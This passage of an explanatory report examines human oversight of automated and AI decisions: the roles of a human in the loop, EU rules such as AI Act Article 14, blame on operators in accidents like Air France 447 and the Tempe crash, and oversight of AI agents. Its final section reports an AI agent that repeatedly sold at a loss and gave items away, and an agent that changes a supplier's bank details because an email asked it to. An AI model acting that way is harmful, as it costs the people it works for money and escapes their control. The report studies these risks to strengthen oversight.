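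The Pennsylvania result may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software was introduced would do as well, since they would never have learned to decide without it. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony. The county could train new staff on cases without scores, but it would have to pay for practice that the software seems to make unnecessary.

People who rely on their own judgement may also get little from a useful tool. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar score using about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Seeing it changed their decisions only modestly, and the effect faded over time. Following the score would have identified the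 children who later had to leave home more accurately than the teams did. But this comparison somewhat favours the score, because the teams had to judge the new report, which the model leaves out by design.

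## Why does the law want a human present if supervision often fails?

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision. A legislature may also want someone to explain the decision, listen to the person it affects, or answer for the result. People who often miss a machine's mistakes might still do these things well, so the evidence on overrides does not settle whether the law should require a human. But each purpose requires a different kind of person with different powers, and legislators rarely specify which purpose they intend.

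### The MABA-MABA trap

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) blame part of this vagueness on what they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The letters stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the two halves of the 1951 Fitts list. Legislators see that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so they add a person and expect the combination to have the strengths of both.

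People often do have strengths that machines lack. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. But it is a mistake to assume that the strengths of people and machines simply add up, because a person and an algorithm working together form a new system that can just as easily combine their weaknesses. The person can slow the machine down and bring in prejudice, while the machine's speed can leave the person no time to consider what is unusual about a case. The person's job also changes, often into one that people do badly, such as staying alert for hours.

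One of the trio's examples comes from the US Navy. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain distrusted the new navigation system, which had proved prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode, which gave him and his crew more control. He did not know that this also made the ship less safe, because manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one.

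### Nine things a human might be for

Before asking whether a human improves a system, someone has to decide what the human is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person can have several of them at once:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the result | A doctor disregards a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because her patient refuses them on religious grounds |
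| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explains to a defendant why he must go to prison for five years |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge passes sentence even though an algorithm might predict reoffending better |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A doctor reads the software's recommendation, makes the diagnosis and takes responsibility for it |
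| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | An agency appoints a reviewer so that it can mention one in its annual report |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each trade that high-frequency software proposes |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of a self-driving lorry |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result |

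Most research on overseers tests their corrective role. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the need for this role with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check. If they failed to reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not show exactly how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, even though reviewed accusations had also often been wrong.

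The powers a person needs depend on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, according to Crootof and colleagues, she needs insight into how the machine reached it but not the power to change it. If the organisation only wants someone to blame, she may not need any powers.

Suppose the housing benefit agency has two candidates for the job of human in the loop. One is a statistician in a back office who knows how the software misreads irregular income and can reverse any refusal. She would be good at correcting errors, but she never meets claimants, so she can't help a woman who wants someone to hear about her overdue wages. The other is a clerk at the counter who listens patiently and can explain every factor in the score. He would do well in the justificatory role, but he can't reverse a decision. Even a single quality can help in one role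 and harm in another, since a slow, careful person is well suited to adding friction to a trading system but would be dangerous in a diving aircraft.

People may also present one role as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a good reason to argue that they catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which casts AI as the doctor's assistant. Doctors may be right that they catch errors, but if the real aim is to reduce errors, a legislator could also demand better software. That option tends to be overlooked when the debate is about keeping the doctor. If the aim is to protect jobs, the public can openly debate what drawbacks it would accept. For example, keeping lorry drivers at the wheel might make shipping more expensive and lead to more accidents.

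### What three EU laws want from a human

None of the EU's three main provisions gives the human a single clear role. Crootof and colleagues analysed the 2021 draft of the AI Act and read its goal of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as a mixture of corrective and dignitary aims. They find it odd that the draft uses the methods of product safety law to address injuries to dignity. The GDPR pairs the right to human intervention with the rights to express a view and contest the decision, which suggests that the human reviewer should listen as well as correct. The staff who supervise complaints under the Digital Services Act could be there to correct mistakes, give reasons or reassure users.

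On Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto ask why human intervention under the GDPR confers legitimacy. A person's presence may imply that somebody is accountable, or it may be largely symbolic. They also find no agreed benchmark for success, which might mean fewer errors or something else. They propose using the EU's current simplification of its digital laws to consider common definitions of oversight, intervention and review. They think lawyers could do this without first settling when and why humans should be involved.

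That order seems hard to follow. A useful definition of "intervention" has to include what the person may do, and the nine roles show that this depends on what the intervention is for. A common vocabulary would still make it easier to see where the three laws differ.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) connect human oversight to fairness in three ways: a person may correct bias and error, give the law someone to hold accountable, and bring empathy to a decision. In their example of empathy, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing, learns that he looks after his siblings, and extends his deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised him.

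They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. Their reasons include its lack of rules on oversight by organisations and on how long oversight must last. The teacher's example also shows why it matters that Article 14 does not require overseers to hear the people affected, since she would have had no reason to extend the deadlines without the conversation.

### People who count because they are not machines

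Koivisto finds a deeper confusion in the word "human". Administrative law traditionally gives power to officials, who hold it through an office with particular qualifications and duties, whereas the newer laws give tasks to "humans". In her view, these "new humans" have authority merely because they are not machines. Universiteit Leiden's report on her lecture describes the figure as a transplant from the language of technology, with an unclear relationship to actual human beings.

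This is not quite fair to the AI Act, since Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. But it does not specify what they must be competent in. An agency might train its caseworkers thoroughly in the scoring software but barely in housing law, and still argue that it had complied.

Koivisto calls the underlying assumption "naïve human exceptionalism", an uncritical belief that people make better decisions than machines. It ranks human decisions highest, automated decisions with a human in the loop second, and fully automated decisions lowest. Legislators seldom defend this ranking. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but no equivalent right against human decisions, however bad. Finland lets public authorities automate only decisions that need no case-by-case discretion, regardless of what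 the technology can do.

The ranking is doubtful as a general rule. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, although the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often improved on faulty scores. People also sometimes prefer to have no human judgement at all. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives the example of a lottery. When the stakes are high and nobody should judge who deserves to win or lose, a mechanical procedure may be fairer because it leaves no room for a person's opinion.

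Crootof and colleagues note that societies have developed ways to question human decision-makers and find flaws in their reasoning, while an algorithm's failures can be hard to identify afterwards. This is a better defence of preferring human decisions than the claim that humans decide better. The preference may really be for the legal controls on officials that Koulu described. But this defence applies to an official who considers a claim and gives reasons for refusing it. It applies much less to a caseworker who confirms a score, because the reasoning that someone would need to question took place in the software.

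Koivisto's political objection is more serious. In human rights law, the important distinction is between the individual and the state, and rights protect people from those who govern them. Talk of "human-centric" technology instead separates humans from machines. This puts a woman who claims housing benefit on the same side as the caseworker who refuses it, although he is exercising the state's power over her. Her dispute is with the government, which uses software as one of its tools. If the minister wants fewer claims to succeed and the caseworker follows instructions, his being human does not protect her.

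The official may not bring much empathy either. Koivisto points out that states wanted officials to work like machines long before they had computers. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant acted "without anger or passion". The example of a teacher who can move a deadline fits poorly with an official trained to treat all files alike.

### Participation, dignity and what a computer can know

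The best arguments for human involvement do not assume that people are more accurate than algorithms. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher bases his argument on legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to impose decisions on people. Algocracy is his term for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. His first worry about it is that organisations collect and use data in secret, which is mainly a matter of privacy. His second is opacity, meaning that people may be unable to understand the reasoning behind a decision even if nobody hides anything.

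Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A respectful process is not enough if it clearly leads to bad decisions. But if only results mattered, the authorities could legitimately mistreat a witness whenever that led to a more accurate verdict. A system that decides accurately but shuts people out is therefore still flawed.

Danaher develops this from an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund treats this as a threat to democracy, and Danaher sees the same threat when algorithms take the experts' place. As algorithms become more accurate, the case for letting them decide gets stronger, and everyone else has less chance to take part in decisions or understand them. Greater accuracy therefore makes Danaher's problem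 worse, even though it weakens the argument for an overseer who corrects errors.

For the benefit claimant, comprehension means learning that the software counted an income mismatch against her, and participation means being able to reply that her employer paid three months' wages at once. In discussing the right to be heard, Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that people can tell their own story only if they know the story others are telling about them and can counter it.

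This supports a hearing more clearly than it supports a human in the loop. Danaher himself warns that someone in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system too complex for people to understand. He also argues that neither resisting such systems nor adapting to them is likely to succeed without risking other things people value in public decisions.

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) argues that people form their identities partly in response to how others see and address them, and that they can resist those descriptions. A person is therefore "incomputable" in the sense that her behaviour can be computed in several ways, each producing a different description of her. Using the same bank records, one model might group the claimant with people who conceal income, and another with people whose employers pay late. If organisations believe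 one of these descriptions and act on it, it shapes her life whether or not it is true.

Hildebrandt would keep machine learning but involve the people it affects in its design, and Crootof and colleagues quote her defence of a right to reject computation or "to be computed in alternative ways". Her argument requires that no single description of a person be final. A caseworker could offer an alternative description if he were willing to see the woman differently, but so could a second model. And a caseworker who has decided that she is cheating fixes her identity as firmly as a score does.

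Crootof and colleagues distinguish strong and weak forms of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, an automated decision about something important treats a person as a mere object by reducing her to her data, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weak form, the human has to do something to show respect, such as consider the person's circumstances or let her contest the decision.

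Evidence about error rates cannot refute the strong form, because the strong form is not about errors. But it is hard to explain how a caseworker who clicks "Confirm" without opening the file shows the claimant any respect. The weak form avoids this problem because it makes respect depend on what the caseworker does, but it then needs the same safeguards as the right to be heard. Dignity also matters a great deal when a court sends someone to prison and very little when software predicts which sewers need repair.

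People do seem to care who decides. A study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their views depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. A welfare agency that wanted claimants to accept its decisions might achieve more by changing where it gets its data than by adding a caseworker.

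### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the main justifications for such a right, including accuracy, participation and the wish to be given reasons. He concluded that none of them supports a general right to have a human decide. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

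One argument against human decisions is that human minds are opaque too. A judge can give reasons, but they may be rationalisations of a decision she had already made. Machine bias also often comes from people, because they produced the data the software learned from. Someone who objects to a biased algorithm may gain nothing by having the decision returned to the officials whose past decisions trained it.

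Huq's alternative would suit a claimant who complains that the software treats people like her unfairly, since a court could order the agency to fix it for everyone. It suits the woman with the overdue wages less well. Software can be right about most people with her figures and still be wrong about her, so she needs a way to get the missing fact considered. That requires someone who will listen when she objects and can act on what she says, but it doesn't require a human to decide every claim.

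### Can a powerless human make a decision legitimate?

Many people who appear to be in the loop have no such power. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues therefore separate two questions that lawyers tend to merge, whether a person can influence the decision and whether someone looking from outside would think so:

| | A person can influence the decision | Nobody can influence the decision |
|---|---|---|
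| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity", such as an ordinary court hearing | "Skeuomorphic humanity", such as a clerk who can only repeat the rules |
| **No person appears to be involved** | "Faux automation", such as a delivery robot that a remote worker steers | "Full automation", such as a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function and survives as decoration, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. *Strange Loops* describes a human equivalent, a clerk in a vehicle registration office who tells a driver that his proof of insurance must be on paper. Because he is talking to a person, he thinks a good argument might persuade her, but she has no authority to make an exception. Connecticut later began to accept digital insurance cards, which the paper says made the system more forgiving but no more human.

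Appearances can have value of their own. Judges must withdraw from a case if they merely seem biased, because people would otherwise lose faith in the courts. Many people also want a human to deliver terrible medical news, even when the doctor cannot change the prognosis. In 2019, a doctor in the United States told a patient over a robot's video screen that he did not have long to live. Although a human had delivered the news, the patient's family was upset that the doctor was not in the room.

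But unlike a patient who hears a terminal diagnosis, the refused claimant may well think she can talk her caseworker out of the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, in which a human's presence calms people without offering them any real recourse. She may spend her time trying to persuade someone who cannot help instead of appealing to someone who can.

On Danaher's account of legitimacy, a person who has no power over a decision can contribute to comprehension but not to participation. A clerk who understands the score and tells the claimant about the income mismatch gives her something useful if she can take the explanation to a colleague or tribunal with the power to reverse the refusal. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person can justify a decision without being able to change it, but the justification is useful to the claimant only if somebody else can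 change it.

A misleading appearance of human control affects the public as well as the individual claimant. Koulu suspected that human involvement serves to make automation look legitimate, and *Strange Loops* describes how this could weaken democratic oversight. Voters who believe that caseworkers decide on housing benefit have no reason to ask whether software should make those decisions. Conversely, users of a social network may blame an algorithm for removing their posts when poorly supported human reviewers made the decision, and then demand less automation when more of it might have helped.

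## Who is held responsible when the overseer could not have prevented the harm?

When an automated system causes harm, people often blame its human supervisor, even if that person could have done little to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a supervisor to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation for safety, because the human operator takes the blame.

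Elish wrote about public blame, mostly in the American press, rather than liability in court. A newspaper may blame a pilot while a judge orders the airline to pay. But she argues that public blame can influence official reports and legal rules, and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their rights.

### What the pilots of Air France 447 could see and do

In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A330, whose computers normally override any pilot input that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and left the pilots in control, and the protection against stalling ended too. The two pilots in the cockpit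 were fairly junior and had mostly flown Airbuses, in which pilots spend more time monitoring than flying.

One of the pilots pulled the nose up, perhaps by instinct, although a pilot has to push it down to recover from a stall. The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. The control sticks gave no physical sign of what the other pilot was doing, so one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. The stall warning was even more confusing. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, but the angle eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

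French investigators listed several causes, including poor feedback from the systems and insufficient training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had known that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

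The pilots, however, had working controls and plenty of height at first, and recovering from a stall is a basic skill. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. The operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, had a better excuse. They shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times still blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

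Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the software error. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when reporters need an explanation before anyone has examined the machine.

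### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
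|---|---|
| 6 | The driver was looking down |
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman, but its designers had not prepared it for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | The system first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The system warned the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

The warning came too late for anyone to react. Elish adds that Uber's software had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver's task was also hard to sustain. For 19 minutes, she had to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, with nothing else to do.

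Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only the driver faced criminal punishment. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on her and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. That is an overstatement, because Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

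The driver was partly to blame. According to the police, she had been streaming a television show. Her job was to watch the road, not to wait for a warning, and an attentive driver might have had several seconds to brake. She could probably have prevented the death, but so could the people at Uber who designed the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and gave her that task. None of those people was convicted.

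### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

No court has yet had to assign blame under Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply to the first high-risk systems in December 2027. The provision could turn overseers into what Elish calls "liability sponges", people who absorb the blame for failures they did not fully control.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can understand, question and stop. It puts no duty on overseers themselves. But after an accident, people can easily treat whatever the overseer could have done as something she failed to do. If the provider's software displayed a notice about automation bias and her employer sent her on a course, both companies can say that they put her in a position to catch the error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers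 and deployers, and argue that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

In a commentary on Article 14 published in May 2026, Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, working environment and understanding of the system. An organisation can grant authority simply by writing it into a job description, but understanding and a suitable environment take time and money. Without them, civil servants are formally accountable for decisions that they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence, according to *Human in the loop*, Leiden University's report on a podcast with Fink. She calls this setting the human up for failure. She also warns organisations not to use a human in the loop as an excuse to cut back other safeguards.

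### What an organisation gains from a nominal human

If overseers absorb blame, an organisation has a reason to appoint one even if she can't do anything useful. The organisation can then advertise that its system has a human in the loop without explaining what the human does, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The claim is difficult to challenge because it may be literally true. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. Their paper is about language and does not measure how common the practice is.

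A nominal human can also bring legal advantages:

- **Fewer rights for the people affected.** A human step can take a decision outside Article 22 GDPR, although since the SCHUFA judgment this is harder to achieve where staff rely heavily on a score.
- **Someone else to blame.** A provider can state in its instructions that a qualified person must check every output. If a harmful output gets through, the provider can say that its customer misused the product, and the customer can say that an employee neglected her job.
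- **Evidence of compliance.** Oversight is easy to document, as Koulu pointed out. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, considers records of assignment and training a poor guide to whether someone can really override a system.

Blaming the overseer may work because lawyers often start by assuming that the overseer was in control. *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) cites research finding that American courts tend to place liability for automated systems on the human in the loop rather than on the company that designed or used the system. It also cites a European Commission expert group, which found that liability laws in the Member States tend to treat the person at the front end, such as the driver of an automated vehicle, as fully in control.

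Data protection law leaves less room for shifting responsibility to the overseer. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data remains accountable, no matter who approved the output. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority confirmed this for AI agents in February 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a lender whose agent proposes to freeze customers' accounts. One employee reviews 300 proposals a day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. According to the book, her approval does not shift responsibility to her, and the lender answers for the frozen accounts. The lender should have acted earlier, when the agent began to rely on something it had inferred about the customers.

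The book adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its proposals. But the CJEU decided a related point in *GP v juris* (2024), holding that a company cannot avoid paying damages under the GDPR merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake.

### Who is liable in the EU

Victims have different claims depending on the kind of harm. For injury, damage to property and loss of data, the most important law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It explicitly includes software and AI. Member States must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Bauer notes that it also gives victims access to evidence. In some cases, for instance where technical complexity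 makes proof excessively difficult, courts will presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

Under the directive, a product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer can supply updates for it, or if the manufacturer adds components or modifies the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. While it has that control, the manufacturer can be liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update the product needs to stay safe. This kind of control is the power to change the product, which overseers rarely have, and it doesn't require anyone to watch the system.

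The directive also prevents manufacturers from using an overseer's mistake to reduce what they owe the victim. If defective software and an inattentive safety driver together injure a pedestrian, she can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from others under national law. The manufacturer can still argue that the software was not defective because the instructions required constant supervision. But courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and over-reliance is easy to foresee. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

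Victims cannot bring a claim under the directive for discrimination or purely financial losses alone. They have to rely on more specific laws, such as those on equal treatment, or on national fault rules. Botero Arcila explains that under a fault rule, the victim typically has to prove that she suffered harm, that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is difficult if she cannot see how the system works.

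In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Victims could have requested evidence about high-risk systems, and courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and, according to Bauer, has not planned a replacement.

The proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. Wilson and colleagues argue that this exclusion would have created an incentive to say that a system had a human in the loop without being more specific. Botero Arcila had recommended that the directive cover every system in which people and AI work together, whatever the person's role.

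### A ranking approved in two minutes

Suppose 80 people apply for a job, and the employer's software ranks them. The software has learned to mark down career breaks, which puts many women who took parental leave near the bottom. A recruiter looks at a list of names and scores for two minutes and approves the top eight for interview. A woman with a two-year break, ranked 61st, is rejected.

The recruiter could have rejected the ranking but had little chance of finding out what was wrong with it. Spending five minutes on each CV would have taken her 6 hours and 40 minutes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking recruitment software against the AI Act, including what information the overseer receives in each case and whether the measures the provider leaves to the employer are feasible. The recruiter received only scores, and her employer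 had allowed no time for anything else.

The rejected woman could try to sue any of the three:

| Defendant | Legal basis | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Product Liability Directive | Poor, because discrimination and a lost job are not enough without, for example, medically recognised psychological harm |
| Provider | National fault rules | Uncertain, because she must prove careless design and causation with evidence that the provider holds |
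| Employer | Equal treatment law | Best, because once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove or justify it |
| Employer | GDPR | Possible, especially if the recruiter's approval was so empty that Article 22 applies |
| Recruiter | National fault rules | Poor, because it is hard to prove that a more careful look at the scores would have changed the result |

The recruiter's approval gives the employer little protection against a claim by the applicant. The recruiter's good intentions don't matter under equal treatment law. But the applicant would have to suspect discrimination before she could bring a claim, and she has seen neither the ranking nor the other 79 applications.

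The recruiter's approval becomes more important once the employer has paid. The employer may ask the provider for reimbursement, and the provider will reply that the contract required a human to review every ranking. The employer may then discipline the recruiter for approving the list too quickly, even though the employer set her workload. In the EU, an employee who acts as a liability sponge is probably more likely to be fired than to be held liable in court.

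### When it is fair to hold the overseer responsible

There are good reasons to have a named person answer for a decision. A recruiter who has to put her name to a ranking has a motive to read it, and to refuse if she can't judge it. Victims also need someone to hold to account, and software cannot be sued, which Corrêa and colleagues give as one reason for assigning oversight to a natural person. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Without a named person, everyone involved can blame someone else. In the Therac-25 case, so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to say who was responsible for what.

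Whether the motive has any effect depends on what the overseer can achieve by taking more care. In economic terms, the threat of paying damages makes extra care worthwhile for her if:

cost of care < (chance of harm without it − chance of harm with it) × damages

Suppose a biased ranking leads to damages of €10,000, and the recruiter overlooks the bias 90 per cent of the time. Spending twenty minutes on the same list of scores might reduce this to 88 per cent, so the extra care is worth 0.02 × €10,000, or €200. If her employer tested the software on past applications, the figure might fall to 10 per cent, which is worth €8,000 for each biased ranking. Liability therefore has far more effect on the employer. If more care would make no difference, no amount of damages gives the recruiter a reason to take it. She may instead follow the software more closely, as the bail judges in Albright's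 study apparently did, because she can cite its recommendation to defend her decision.

Few employees could pay a large award, so holding the recruiter liable may also leave the victim without full compensation. To find a way to share liability, Chiodo and colleagues turn to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. This rule would be harder to apply to hiring, because courts can estimate years of exposure but cannot easily measure how much of a decision came from the recruiter and how much from the software. Victims also lost part of their compensation if one employer had gone out of business. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within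 months, and a victim can now claim the whole sum from any responsible employer.

It is fair to hold an overseer responsible if she had enough time, information and power to prevent the error. The recruiter had only the power. The safety driver in Tempe had the power to brake and, if she had been watching the road, probably the time and information as well, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. The Air France pilots had the controls and a few minutes, but their instruments confused them. Even an overseer who had all three may not be the only person at fault. The manager who bought the recruitment software and allowed two minutes for each ranking had months to have it tested, could have demanded the results and was free not to use it. If the law requires a named person to answer for the ranking, she would be a better choice than the recruiter.

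## Can humans control AI agents and systems more capable than themselves?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as reading emails, changing records and sending money. It can act faster than anyone can check, and some of its actions cannot be undone. People therefore control agents mainly by deciding beforehand what they may do. Nobody knows whether such limits would constrain a system far more capable than the people who set them.

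*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A newer version of Claude with better oversight tools did much better at Anthropic, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. A supervisor who saw only one discounted sale would have had little reason to object, because the losses built up over many sales.

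### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle 600 supplier invoices a day. A person could step in at different points:

| What the agent does | What a person could do |
|---|---|
| Reads an emailed invoice | Check a sample later, since a misreading does no harm until the agent acts on it |
| Matches the invoice to an order | Watch the rate of mismatches and correct individual ones before payment |
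| Changes the supplier's bank details because an email asked it to | Approve the change, ideally after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
| Schedules the payment for that evening | Stop it at any time before the evening |
| Sends the money | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it |
| Records the invoice as settled | Compare the record with the bank statement |

If each invoice takes ten actions and each approval takes 20 seconds, approving everything would take more than 33 hours a day. A company that approved only changes of bank details and payments above €10,000 might have 30 approvals a day, which would take two hours at four minutes each. Nobody would then check an ordinary payment before it was sent. The company can still have the agent schedule payments instead of sending them at once, which keeps each one reversible for a few hours.

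Article 14 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply to this agent. Nannini and colleagues classify invoice and payment agents as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. An agent that decided who was entitled to housing benefit would be high-risk, even if it used the same model and worked the same way.

Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority has adopted a different test, the "rule of 2", under which an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process input from untrusted sources, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect individuals. The supplier agent reads invoices from outsiders, has access to bank details and pays people, some of them sole traders. Under this rule it needs human oversight, whatever its category under the AI Act.

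### How Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the requirements in Article 14(4) "presuppose a control framework that is difficult to establish" for agents. The drafters assumed that an overseer can follow what the system is doing in real time and can halt it or reverse its actions. Neither assumption is certain to hold when agents work at superhuman speed, interact with other agents and reason in ways that people understand poorly. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. A rollback needs an earlier safe state to return to, and no such state exists once a company has paid the wrong account.

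This criticism applies more strongly to reversing an AI system's actions than to stopping the system. A manager who notices something odd can press a stop button without having predicted the problem, and a payment agent can halt safely between two transfers. Article 14 requires that the system can halt in a safe state, so a provider could comply with the stop-button requirement even if the button could not recover money already transferred.

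Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act places only limited duties on deployers and does not clearly oblige them to carry out complex oversight measures that the provider has specified. Many providers build agents on another company's model, and the Act does not require that company to disclose enough about the model's behaviour for close oversight.

Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if the provider's risk assessment shows that an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then needs safeguards that work in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. Article 14 therefore does not require a human to approve every irreversible action. For example, a mistaken payment to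 a supplier usually costs only money, but wrongly stopping a family's housing benefit could leave them unable to pay the rent.

Approvals can slow an agent down so much that the company is tempted to drop them. Nannini and colleagues propose pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. If a €40,000 payment is waiting for approval, the agent would keep matching other invoices but would not record that payment's invoice as settled. They would also set the level of oversight for each action according to its risk, but they say no existing software can do this in the way Article 14 requires. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace.

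### Setting the limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop Baum and Laux's idea of anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before a system acts. The person responsible for the agent writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the supplier agent, it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** pay valid invoices on time and take discounts for early payment.
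- **Authorisation boundaries:** send no more than €10,000 without approval, and nothing to an account that is not on the approved list.
- **Considerations:** treat small suppliers fairly, even if large ones offer better discounts.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to a person if bank details change or the agent is unsure whether an invoice is genuine.

The agent works within this agenda, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision. Similarly, the supplier agent could keep paying small firms last without breaking a contract, and someone who approved payments one by one might never notice.

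Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology:

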